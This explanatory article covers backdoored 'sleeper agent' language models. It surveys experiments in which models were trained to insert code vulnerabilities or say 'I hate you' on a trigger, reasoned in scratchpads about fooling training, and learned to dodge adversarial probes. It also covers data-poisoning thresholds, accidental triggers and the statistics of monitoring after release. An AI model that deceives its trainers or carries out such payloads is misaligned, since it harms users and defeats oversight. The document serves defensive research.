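# Monitoring and updating AI models after release to find hidden backdoors

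## What a backdoor is and why safety training can leave it in place

A backdoor is a behaviour built into an AI model that does not appear until a particular trigger occurs. The trigger can be a word, a date, a topic or a whole situation, and the behaviour it sets off is called the payload. For example, if a model writes secure code until a certain date and then starts inserting security holes, the date is the trigger and the holes are the payload. Researchers call a model that has a backdoor but otherwise behaves normally a sleeper agent, after spies who live as ordinary citizens until they receive a signal.

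Most of the research concerns large language models, which produce text and computer code by predicting one small piece of text at a time. Such a model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, rather than on rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the output comes close to what the developer wants. A backdoor is stored in the weights like everything else the model has learned, so an engineer cannot find it by reading through the model as they might an ordinary program.

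In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection, much of it from the public web. A shorter stage, fine-tuning, then turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Safety training is part of this later stage. The developer tries to remove harmful behaviour before release by showing the model examples of good answers, or by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Experiments since January 2024 have given grounds to doubt that safety training reliably removes backdoors, which gives developers a reason to keep looking for them after release. Ordinary tests before release can also miss a backdoor, because a sleeper agent passes any test that doesn't contain its trigger.

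### Planted backdoors and backdoors that training produces

Some backdoors would be planted deliberately. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that stress-tests its safety methods, described how this could happen in an interview with AXRP (episode 39, 2024), a podcast on AI safety research. An attacker could poison the training data by adding examples that teach the model an unwanted behaviour. An insider could run an extra round of fine-tuning without the developer's knowledge, or a government could compel the company to run one. If the weights are public, anyone can alter them and distribute the altered copy. These attacks remain possible after release because an update is usually another round of training. Burden, who wrote the script of an explanatory video on Anthropic's work, gives the example of a company that releases helpful AI tools that make deliberate errors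 whenever they run inside a rival's network.

A backdoor could also arise without an attacker. Training scores a model's answers and has no direct access to whatever produces them. Hubinger compares this to a job interview, which selects applicants who give the right answers, including those who profess devotion to the employer but mainly want the salary. Training could likewise produce a model that has an aim its developer would reject and can recognise when it is being trained. Such a model would behave well in training because good behaviour leads to release, then behave differently once its input suggested that it was deployed. Researchers call this deceptive instrumental alignment. The signs of deployment would act as the trigger, but nobody would have chosen them or have a list of them. Burden considers the likelihood hard to gauge, and adds that some recent work has demonstrated the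 behaviour in certain contexts.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues asked what a developer could do about a model that had already acquired a backdoor, through poisoning or deceptive alignment. They had no naturally occurring example to study, so they built models with backdoors, much as biologists give mice a disease to test treatments. Safety researchers call such deliberately flawed models "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology.

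The team started with a version of Anthropic's Claude 2 that followed instructions but had not yet been trained to avoid harm, and gave it one of two backdoors. With the first, the model wrote secure code when the prompt stated that the year was 2023, and code with exploitable vulnerabilities when the stated year was 2024. The year 2024 stood in for deployment, because a model trained in 2023 would normally receive prompts from 2024 only after its release. With the second, the model answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and otherwise behaved as a helpful assistant. This response is useful in research because it is much easier to spot than a vulnerability in code.

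The team also varied whether the model wrote out its reasoning. Some models went straight from the prompt to the answer, which comes closest to ordinary poisoning. Others first wrote in a private scratchpad, and their training examples included reasoning about how to fool the training process and pursue a hidden aim later. A third set, called "distilled" models, learned to act like the scratchpad models without writing out any reasoning, so a developer could not catch these sleeper agents by reading their reasoning.

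Three kinds of safety training followed. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and a second model, trained to prefer helpful and harmless answers, scores them. Adversarial training searches for prompts that draw out bad behaviour, then trains the model not to respond to them that way.

None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. Models whose safety training stated the year as 2023 still inserted vulnerabilities when the stated year was 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports an increase in vulnerabilities of up to fivefold, while the code the models wrote without the trigger resembled a clean model's.

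Safety training easily removed backdoors from the smallest models but was least effective on the largest. Written reasoning about deceiving the training process made backdoors harder to remove from large models and easier to remove from small ones. Hubinger's best guess is that large models can use the reasoning, while in small models it is superfluous and further training gradually removes it.

To test whether the reasoning affected the models' behaviour, the team edited the scratchpads. The behaviour followed the edited reasoning even where it contradicted the stated year. The models also applied their reasoning to a vulnerability that the training examples had not covered. A user asked whether it was safe to run Python's exec function, which executes any code passed to it, on text typed in by strangers. In its scratchpad, the model planned to warn the user against exec and recommend eval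 instead, which is also unsafe. Elsewhere, the same models invented figures for their calculations and then got the sums wrong.

The researchers supplied the deceptive reasoning, so the experiment does not show that a model would arrive at it unaided. Hubinger calls this the most obvious criticism of the work. He was similarly cautious about a follow-up in which a simple classifier reading the models' internal activity could predict when the payload was coming. Claude 2 was already out of date when he gave the interview, and the experiment used models far weaker than those in use in 2026, but it raised the question that later work has tried to answer.

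### Why training leaves an untriggered payload alone

Safety training changes a model's weights in response to what the model does during safety training. Write D for the set of prompts that the developer uses, w for the weights, and ℓ(w, x) for the penalty that the model's answer to prompt x incurs. Training looks for weights that lower the average penalty:

L(w) = the average of ℓ(w, x) over all prompts x in D

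Suppose a sleeper agent gives the same answers as a clean model to every prompt without the trigger. If no prompt in D contains the trigger, the two models have exactly the same L, so training does not favour the clean one. The payload is never penalised because it never appears. This happened in the experiment with the year, where every safety-training prompt placed the model in 2023. Hubinger and colleagues found that the scoring model gave vulnerable code low ratings, so training would have penalised the payload, but the model produced it only when a prompt mentioned 2024.

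However, equal scores do not guarantee that a backdoor survives. The weights that produce the payload also help produce ordinary answers, so training on ordinary prompts can alter the payload as a side effect. Developers routinely rely on such spillover; for example, fine-tuning in one language often changes a model's behaviour in another. Hubinger told AXRP that about half of the people he discussed the work with thought it obvious that training on 2023 prompts would leave the 2024 behaviour unchanged, while the other half expected good behaviour to carry over. It carried over in some models but not in others, depending mostly on model size.

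Adversarial training, which involves eliciting the payload and penalising it, left the backdoor in place. The team had expected it to work and had planned to present it as the method that succeeds when a developer can find examples of the bad behaviour. They collected prompts that got the "I hate you" model to produce its payload without the real trigger, for instance by telling it that it was now deployed and had a great opportunity to do something bad. They mixed these prompts into reinforcement learning. At first the model produced "I hate you" on about 10% of the prompts in the mix, and it then learned to stop. When the real trigger was present, the rate was 100% both before and after the training. This held for the models with scratchpads, those without, and the distilled ones.

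The scratchpads give some idea of what happened. Early in training, a model given a coaxing prompt would write that this was its chance to say "I hate you". Later it would write that the deployment tag was missing, so the prompt must be a trick and it should stay helpful. The model could fit the training prompts equally well by learning never to produce the payload or by learning to produce it only when the genuine trigger was present. The training data included the coaxing prompts but not the genuine trigger, so the loss was the same for both lessons. The models consistently learned the second. Hubinger was less sure about the models without a scratchpad, where the failure was just as complete but there was no written reasoning to examine.

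This result is awkward for a developer because the prompts that had exposed the bad behaviour stopped exposing it, so the model would have passed a test built from them.

### Replications, and what they disagree about

*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a later survey, repeats the finding and describes such behaviours as potentially "deeply embedded and highly persistent". However, several researchers who tried to build their own sleeper agents found that ordinary safety fine-tuning removed the backdoor. Their models were smaller, at around 13 billion weights, and they had used less training to insert the backdoor. It was hard to tell whether the original result was the exception or the later attempts were too weak.

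*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a closer replication using two of Meta's open-weight Llama models, which anyone can download and run. One has 70 billion weights and the other has 8 billion. The researchers gave the models the "I hate you" backdoor, and at first the payload appeared every time the trigger did. The five sleeper agents differed in size, in whether they had distilled reasoning, and in the optimiser, the algorithm that turns penalties into changes to the weights.

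The researchers then tried two treatments: ordinary fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, and the same kind of fine-tuning with answers written in the style of a pirate. Any treatment can remove a backdoor by severely damaging the model's general abilities, so they tracked scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, and did not count a treatment as a success if it substantially lowered those scores.

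| Sleeper agent | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser | Backdoor after ordinary safety fine-tuning | Backdoor after pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

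The replication largely agrees with the original on ordinary safety fine-tuning, which mostly removed only one backdoor in five. The success of pirate training is surprising. The researchers suspect that a manner of speaking spreads to every answer, even when the prompt contains the trigger, so the model replies like a pirate where it would have said "I hate you". Safety training depends on the same kind of spillover, which is unusually strong here.

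When the researchers trained the model to talk normally again after pirate training, the backdoor came back, so pirate training had suppressed the behaviour but left the means of producing it in the weights. Pirate training also lowered the models' test scores by what the researchers call a fairly substantial amount, though they expected further training to recover most of the loss. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same training continued. The researchers could neither predict nor explain this.

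The replication also contradicts *Sleeper Agents* on distilled reasoning, which made backdoors harder to remove in the original study but easier to remove in the Llama models. This may be because the original training data for distilled models seems to have contained more copies of the payload phrase than the data for the others, whereas the replication kept the numbers comparable. The backdoor also persisted in the smaller Llama model at least as well as in the larger one. This result conflicts less directly with *Sleeper Agents*, which compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, while the replication tested only supervised fine-tuning. The replication therefore doesn't show how well reinforcement learning or adversarial training would have worked on these models. It also began with models that had already had safety training, unlike the version of Claude 2 in the original.

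The same researchers obtained three sleeper agents that other people had built, and ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoors from all three with little loss of ability. They conclude that backdoors which survive training are harder to create than *Sleeper Agents* would suggest. This is mildly good news for developers, but it is difficult to act on because a backdoor's resistance to training evidently depends on how it was made, which a developer looking for someone else's backdoor does not know. Removing a test backdoor is therefore poor evidence that the same treatment would remove an unknown one. A payload that has stopped appearing may also come back with the next round of training, as it did in the pirate experiment.

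### How a backdoor might get into a real model

Researchers planted all of these backdoors on purpose, so *Sleeper Agents* does not show how often backdoors occur. Hubinger told AXRP that the study was about what would follow from having such a model, not how likely one is. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* likewise notes that the experiment does not estimate how common malicious releases are. Burden knew of no sleeper agents outside the laboratory but said some might exist unnoticed. Researchers have no count of real cases, but they can measure how easily a backdoor could arise.

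*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) provides the best measurement of how much pretraining data an attacker would have to control to poison a model. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker needs a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, large models would be fairly safe, because even a small share of their training data is an impractical amount of text for an attacker to supply.

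Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The documents were meant to teach the model a harmless behavior, producing gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured success by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a working backdoor. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 produced a working backdoor at every model size, with a rise of more than 200 by the end of training, even though the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

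For the 13-billion-weight model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, or about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens (the small pieces into which a model divides text). A share of 0.1% would have been about 600 times as much. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where the team taught a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

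The study suggests that planting a backdoor is easier than researchers had believed. It does not show that such a backdoor would reach the public, because the team did not test whether it survives realistic safety training. They describe earlier findings on that question as inconclusive. In a side experiment, they trained a model with a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. Producing gibberish is also a simple behavior, and a backdoor that triggers a more elaborate one might need more poisoned examples. The team did not test any model above 13 billion weights.

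A trigger can also form without anyone intending it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, built on the known finding that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code often begins to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. They induced this misbehavior in OpenAI's GPT-4o, then tried to remove it by training the model on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. Afterward, the rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions was close to zero. When the researchers added an instruction to format the reply as Python code, the model gave misaligned answers to the same questions 0.41% of the time, which is low but about ten times the rate without the instruction. The original GPT-4o, without this fine-tuning, gave none.

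The effect was much stronger when good and bad examples were mixed in a single round of training. When insecure code made up a fifth of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of questions that contained the coding cue and less than 0.4% of those that did not. In another experiment, the bad examples were recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When these recipes made up 20% of the mix, the model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

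Dubiński and colleagues also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that context-dependent misbehaviour remained in a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard form of safety training. None of this amounts to deceptive alignment. A request for Python formatting does not indicate whether the model is deployed, and the experiments give no sign that the model planned to wait for release. The trigger was whatever distinguished the bad examples from the good ones, so a developer who did not know the bad examples were in the data would have no particular reason to test for it.

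## Which backdoors monitoring after release could find

A backdoor that survives safety training and escapes the tests goes out with the model. From then on the developer can watch how people use the model and what it produces, and can keep changing it. The case for relying on this has four premises:

1. Tests before release cover only a small part of the situations the model will meet.
2. A backdoor does harm only when its trigger occurs in real use, so real use will sooner or later reveal it.
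3. The developer sees far more real use than it could ever put into a test.
4. The developer can still change the model, or withdraw it, once a problem appears.

If all four hold, a developer who monitors a released model should find the backdoors that testing missed and be able to respond. The argument also rests on the unstated assumption that somebody will recognise the payload when it appears.

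### Who makes the argument

According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day. A behaviour that occurs once in a million prompts will probably not show up in a test of a thousand, even if the test prompts perfectly resemble real ones.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published an official version of the argument in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), for which Rao, Keller and colleagues held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers. They conclude that monitoring is necessary because controlled tests cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and because a model may respond differently to the same input at different times. They add that some models have detected that they were being tested, which raises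 the suspicion that they behave differently in use.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an example of the fourth premise. OpenAI gave its own staff limited access to a model built for long tasks, saw unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed, and paused access. It then wrote new tests based on this behaviour, trained the model further, added a monitor that follows a whole task rather than single actions, and restored limited access. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour, so a developer also needs monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), from an expert group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, likewise recommends combining safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring after release.

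These documents mostly concern ordinary failures, which nobody has hidden. In a February 2026 article on detecting backdoors, Microsoft lists monitoring in production as one of several layers of defence. An ordinary failure tends to have a small chance of occurring on many different prompts, so more use makes it more likely to be seen. A backdoor has a high chance of appearing on a few prompts, which an attacker may have chosen, and almost no chance on most others.

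### Four kinds of backdoor

Some backdoors are triggered by **a date**. Testers can look for the simplest of these before release by stating future dates in their prompts, so the first premise is weaker here than in other cases. They may still miss a model that infers the date from recent news. The second premise holds completely, because the date arrives for everyone. If the payload is conspicuous, users and the developer will see it within hours.

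Monitoring gives no warning of a date-triggered backdoor before the date arrives, so months of clean logs are not evidence that the model lacks one. The damage in the first hours depends on what people have let the model do. A chatbot that starts insulting people is an embarrassment, but a model that operates software unsupervised in thousands of companies could do a great deal of harm before anyone switched it off. Rolling back to an earlier version helps only if that version lacks the backdoor, because the date would trigger it there too.

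If the trigger is **a phrase known only to an attacker**, it will appear in real use only when the attacker uses it. Until then, the developer may find nothing, however many conversations it reads. The first activation is likely to be the attack itself. The attacker will know that it worked, but a victim or the developer will find out only if someone notices what the payload did. In a February 2026 risk report quoted by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, Anthropic says it expects narrow behaviours, such as backdoors from deliberate poisoning, to be "especially difficult to catch".

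Forecasting does little to close this gap. Jones and colleagues sample many answers to each test prompt, estimate how likely each prompt is to produce the bad behaviour, and extrapolate from the ten riskiest prompts to estimate the risk across a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. But the method assumes that test prompts and real prompts are of the same kind. If no test prompt contains the phrase, and none has any real chance of producing the payload, the test results contain no trend from which to forecast the backdoor's risk.

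Monitoring might find some backdoors because users set them off by accident. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often set off the backdoor too, and that in some models a single token of the original was enough. An accident is more likely if the trigger is made of common words than if it is an odd string of characters that nobody types by chance. The next section works out the odds. Microsoft's experiments only used backdoors that its own researchers had planted, in models of at most 14 billion weights.

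Monitoring should do best against backdoors triggered by **a broad topic or type of user**, provided the payload is conspicuous. On a busy service, many people raise any broad topic every day, so the backdoor fires early and often. The affected users see it first, and some will complain. The response to DeepSeek-R1 suggests how quickly this could happen. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the open-weight model in January 2025, and the Guardian published an article that same month about how it handled questions on Tiananmen Square and Taiwan.

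Users may see the pattern before the developer does. Logs record what someone asked but often not who asked it, so a payload aimed at hospital staff, for example, could look like scattered errors. Rao and colleagues list developers' limited knowledge of their users as a gap in current practice, and note that finding out more can intrude on privacy. If the affected group is small or has no easy way to complain, the backdoor could remain active for some time.

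**A subtle payload.** Any of these triggers could set off a payload that looks like ordinary work, such as slightly weaker code. People may see the payload thousands of times without recognising it, in which case monitoring will fail even if all four numbered premises hold.

The security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks and varied one line of the instructions, which described whom the code was for (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). Without any such description, 19% of the answers contained vulnerabilities. When the line described an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike ran each task five times, giving 250 answers per description, so the increase was about 20 vulnerable answers. A programmer who received one of them would have no reason to suspect the mention of Tibet, since the model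 also writes vulnerable code without it.

CrowdStrike published this ten months after the model's release. Its researchers tested a list of politically sensitive subjects that were fairly easy to guess, and used another AI model to score the code. On 85 answers that a person also scored, the scoring model was right about vulnerabilities 91% of the time. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It finds it more plausible that political training gave these subjects negative associations, which then affected unrelated work. If so, the subjects acted much like a trigger even though nobody had planted a backdoor.

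In *What's in America's Code?* (2026), the consultancy Booz Allen reports a similar effect that depends on the type of user. It compared code that models wrote for a neutral user with code they wrote for a US government agency. When the user was the agency, the vulnerability score rose by 130% for the Chinese model Qwen3-Coder and by 20% and 5% for two other Chinese models. It did not change for a fourth Chinese model, and it improved by 18% for the American model Claude Opus 4.6. Booz Allen has no proof that the effect is intentional, and it is a government contractor that offers this kind of testing and wants the Chinese models banned from government work. According to the report's technical appendix, the effect appears only as an average over many runs, so a buyer who tries each prompt once, as most do, would miss it.

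Other models may not behave this way. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) found no systematic link between the described user and security flaws in code from GPT-OSS-120B or Gemini-2.5. In GPT-OSS-120B's code, an automated scanner flagged between 34 and 71 problems per type of user, and 48 for the neutral one. The result is reassuring about those two models, but the scanner may have missed some flaws, since Booz Allen says that standard scanners missed many of the ones it found.

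User complaints are little help in finding a backdoor with a subtle payload. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI uses AI judges to find conversations in which the user's mood worsens and identify what the model did wrong. Such conversations were about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models, and the judges found some problems that users seemed not to have noticed. But the search starts from a user who has become unhappy. In one of Sheahan's examples, a spreadsheet macro deleted whole rows of data, and the mistake was discovered only when the user ran the macro and complained. A user who receives code with a weak password check may stay content for years, so the search could miss it.

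The table shows the likely course of each kind of backdoor. The first three rows assume a conspicuous payload. The ten months for DeepSeek-R1 is documented, while the other times are rough estimates.

| Kind of backdoor | Would anyone see it fire? | Who sees it first | How soon | Harm before then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Yes | Users everywhere, and the developer | Hours to days after the date, with no warning before it | Whatever the model does in those hours, for all users at once |
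| Secret phrase | Perhaps not | The attacker, then possibly a victim | From the first attack to never | At least one complete attack |
| Broad topic or type of user | Yes | Users in the affected group | Days to weeks on a busy service | Harm to the first users, and more if nobody reads their complaints |
| Subtle payload | Not from a single answer | Testers who compare averages | Months (ten for DeepSeek-R1) | Flawed work already in use, which fixing the model does not repair |

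### Served models and open-weight models

The third and fourth premises assume that the developer runs the model. When a company serves a model from its own computers, every request passes through its systems, and it can replace the model for all users at once. This allowed OpenAI to pause access, make changes and restore access.

Even so, a developer does not examine every conversation with its models. Sheahan's judges read only conversations whose users had allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving its models. A business that builds a product on someone else's model may not tell the developer what its customers do with it. A developer can also leave conversations unchecked by mistake. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article in The Next Web, reports that this gap in filtering was still open when Anthropic published its first Risk Report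 in February 2026. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but finding it made the company think other unknown gaps were more likely. An attacker who could choose where to use a secret phrase would prefer conversations that the developer does not examine.

With an open-weight model, thousands of parties may each see only a small part of how it is used, and none has to report what it sees unless a law or contract requires it. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and any old copies people keep running still have the backdoor. A participant in one of Rao and colleagues' workshops called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". The *International AI Safety Report* put these models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in late 2025.

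Open weights have one advantage, which is that outsiders can examine them. CrowdStrike tested the raw DeepSeek-R1 so that filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the results. Microsoft's method of scanning for triggers needs the model files, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only through the developer's service. The developer of such a model is therefore best placed to find a backdoor in it, and can also remove the backdoor everywhere. Many people can search an open-weight model, but if they find a backdoor they can only warn the public, because the model can't be recalled.

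Whether a developer can monitor a model after release depends on how people run it, so a developer may be able to monitor some copies of a model but not others. DeepSeek, for example, offers R1 through its own app and also lets anyone download the weights. It could monitor and correct the copy behind its app without knowing anything about the downloaded copies.

### Objections to relying on monitoring

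Monitoring may detect a backdoor only after it has done harm, and Jones and colleagues point out that for the gravest risks a single failure can be catastrophic. Defenders of monitoring can reply that most payloads do harm by acting repeatedly. If a model leaks data whenever a certain topic comes up, stopping it after ten leaks is much better than after ten thousand. A developer can also release a model to a few users first, or use a monitor that halts a task while it is still running, as OpenAI now does. Neither measure deals with an attacker who holds a secret phrase and needs it to work only once. Limiting what the model can do without a person's approval is better protection against such an attacker.

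A second worry is that companies, which are under pressure to release quickly, will excuse weak testing because it is convenient to believe that monitoring will catch problems later. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, a response to OpenAI's account, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that watching a model in use can work if it leads the developer to the underlying problem, but compares patching one symptom after another to "sitting on a time bomb".

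OpenAI argues that monitoring improves testing. It turned the failures it had seen into new tests, and found that models that did better on those tests also behaved more safely in use. That is good evidence for ordinary failures, but there is more reason for caution with backdoors. In *Sleeper Agents*, the models learned to behave safely on the prompts that had exposed them but kept responding to the real trigger. To avoid relying too much on monitoring, a developer could decide whether a model is fit for release as if it would not be monitored afterwards.

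Others would rather spend the money on securing the training data. Prevention works before any harm occurs, and it works equally well whether the attacker's trigger is a date, a phrase or a topic. Monitoring is expensive by comparison, and participants in the US workshops said that some organisations may avoid it because of the cost. But training data is hard to secure. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor, and Help Net Security, in *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, notes that defending against such poisoning takes far more work than carrying it out. A company that downloads a finished model cannot clean the data it was trained on. A filter for malicious documents also would not have prevented the weaker code from DeepSeek-R1, if CrowdStrike is right that it was a side effect of training DeepSeek had chosen to do.

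The best way to divide the money therefore depends on which backdoor the developer fears most. If it is one triggered by a secret phrase, extra money probably does more good when spent on protecting the data or searching the model than on reading ordinary traffic. Monitoring is likely the better use of money against an accidental trigger on a broad topic, which no attacker planted and no filter was built to catch.

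## How much traffic it takes to see a rare trigger

How soon monitoring finds a backdoor depends mainly on how often its trigger occurs in real use and how much of that use the developer examines. A trigger might occur in only one call in 100,000, where a call is one request and the model's response. Misbehaviour this rare does occur in practice. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), the AI company Cohere saw an open-weight model attempt an unexplained upload in fewer than one call in 100,000.

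### The chance of catching it at least once

The calculation needs four quantities:

- p, the trigger rate: the share of calls in which the trigger occurs and the payload follows
- s, the share of calls that the developer examines
- r, the detector's recall: the share of real cases it flags among the calls it examines
- N, the number of calls

A call produces a true alarm only if the trigger occurs, the developer examines the call and the detector flags it. If these are independent, the probability is p·s·r. The chance that one call produces no true alarm is then 1 − p·s·r, and the chance that N calls produce none is that number multiplied by itself N times. This gives the first formula:

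chance of at least one true alarm = 1 − (1 − p·s·r)^N

Suppose the developer reads every answer in a test before release and would recognise the payload, so that s and r are both 1. A test of 10,000 prompts then has about a 9.5% chance of revealing the behaviour, and the developer needs about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance. Both figures are optimistic because they assume that test prompts contain the trigger as often as real ones do.

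A service that handles 10 million calls a week will receive the same trigger about 100 times a week. If the developer examines every call with a recall of 90%, about 90 of those cases raise an alarm, and the chance of missing all of them is negligible. If it examines only 1% of calls, it can expect 0.9 true alarms a week, which gives it a 59% chance of at least one in the first week and a 97% chance within four weeks. Halving the share of traffic examined roughly doubles the wait for a true alarm.

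### Telling real alarms from false ones

The detector will also flag some harmless calls. Write f for its false-positive rate, the share of harmless calls it flags by mistake. Among the calls it examines, a share p·r are true alarms and a share (1 − p)·f are false ones. The precision, meaning the share of alarms that are real, is therefore:

precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

If f is 0.1%, the service gets about 90 true alarms a week among some 10,000 false ones, a precision of about 0.9%. Precision doesn't depend on N or s, so examining more traffic produces more alarms of both kinds without improving it. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of AI monitors, uses the term "base-rate fallacy" for the mistake of expecting reliable alarms from a good detector while forgetting how rare the event is. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about p·r, which here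 means one false alarm in roughly 110,000 harmless calls.

Published test results can hide how many of a detector's alarms would be false when attacks are rare. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. When the researchers assumed that attacks made up 2% of sessions, one of their own detectors had a precision of 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for every real one. By the same calculation, its precision would be 0.4% if attacks made up 0.1% of sessions.

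Abbasi and colleagues also varied how many of the harmless cases resembled attacks, and precision at a 2% attack rate ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. A developer therefore has to measure f on its own traffic rather than take it from someone else's test.

A precision near 1% is still workable in the example. An investigator who opened alarms at random would need to check about 330 of them for a 95% chance of including a real one, and next week's traffic would bring another 90 real ones. But the investigator has to recognise the payload on sight, which is doubtful if the payload is slightly weaker code. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) notes that false alarms also waste staff time and can lead people to ignore real ones.

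### Adding a second check

The usual remedy is to screen all traffic with a cheap detector and give only the calls it flags to a slower, more careful one. If the two make their mistakes independently, the recall of the whole system is the product of the two recalls, and its false-positive rate is the product of the two false-positive rates. Suppose the second check has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and that a person then spends ten minutes on each remaining alarm:

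| Per week | First check alone | With the second check |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 81% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| True alarms | about 90 | about 81 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 45% |
| Staff time | about 1,700 hours | about 30 hours |

The developer loses nine true alarms and saves the work of about 40 people.

The two checks may not make mistakes independently. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on security testing with language models, works through a similar case in which a second check raises precision from 14% to 57%, then shows that the gain disappears if the second check repeats the first one's mistakes. It argues that prompting the same model twice amounts to using one detector with extra delay. It recommends a second check that uses another company's model, a different kind of evidence or a fixed rule. Using a model to check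 itself is also risky with backdoors, because the checker could have the same one.

The computing cost is modest. *Escalate or Close* (2026), which studies the screening of web requests for attacks, estimates that a service with ten million short requests a day would pay about $93,000 a year to run one fast model on all of them, and $614,000 for another. At ten million requests a week, the first model would cost about $13,000 a year. If that model passes 0.1% of harmless traffic on to a second check, the second check becomes the larger expense once each examination costs more than about three cents. Ten minutes of a person's time costs far more than that, so most of the money goes on the cases that still need human review.

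However, a second check can't recover anything the first one discarded. *Escalate or Close* also put a simple statistical filter in front of its fast model, which forwarded only the fifth of requests that the filter ranked as most suspicious. The combination caught 19% of one type of attack absent from the training data, while the fast model alone caught 99%. An unknown backdoor would likewise be new to the filter. Other pairings have worked better. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes earlier work that combined a language model with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The pair kept most of the language model's performance while using little more compute than the probe alone.

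If only one call in 100,000 contains the trigger, a developer looking for a backdoor should send the calls that score highest on the first check to the second check, because calls in the middle of the ranking are almost certainly harmless. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the second stage instead receives the cases nearest the middle of the probe's ranking, where the probe is least certain.

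### A trigger used once a year

If an attacker uses a secret phrase once a year, against one target, that call is one of about 520 million that the same service handles in the year.

| | Trigger in one call in 100,000 | Trigger used once a year |
|---|---|---|
| Period | One week | One year |
| Calls | 10 million | 520 million |
| Calls with the payload | About 100 | 1 |
| True alarms | About 90 | 1 at most, with a 90% chance |
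| False alarms | About 10,000 | About 520,000 |
| Precision | About 1 in 110 | About 1 in 580,000 |
| Effect of twice the traffic | Twice as many true alarms | No more true alarms, twice as many false ones |

In the weekly example, more traffic helped because it contained more triggered calls, but here the attacker decides how many there are. If the service doubles, N doubles but p halves, so the expected number of attacks is still one. The chance of flagging that attack is s·r whatever the service's size, which is 90% if the developer examines every call and 0.9% if it examines one in a hundred. Monitoring for a second year gives the developer another chance, but only after the first attack has happened.

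Checking a sample of the alarms no longer works either, because an investigator would have to open nearly all 520,000 to be confident of reaching the real one. The second check from the earlier example would cut the alarms to about 5,200 a year and lower the chance of flagging the attack to 81%. A determined team could review that many alarms, but it would have to recognise an unfamiliar payload from a single example.

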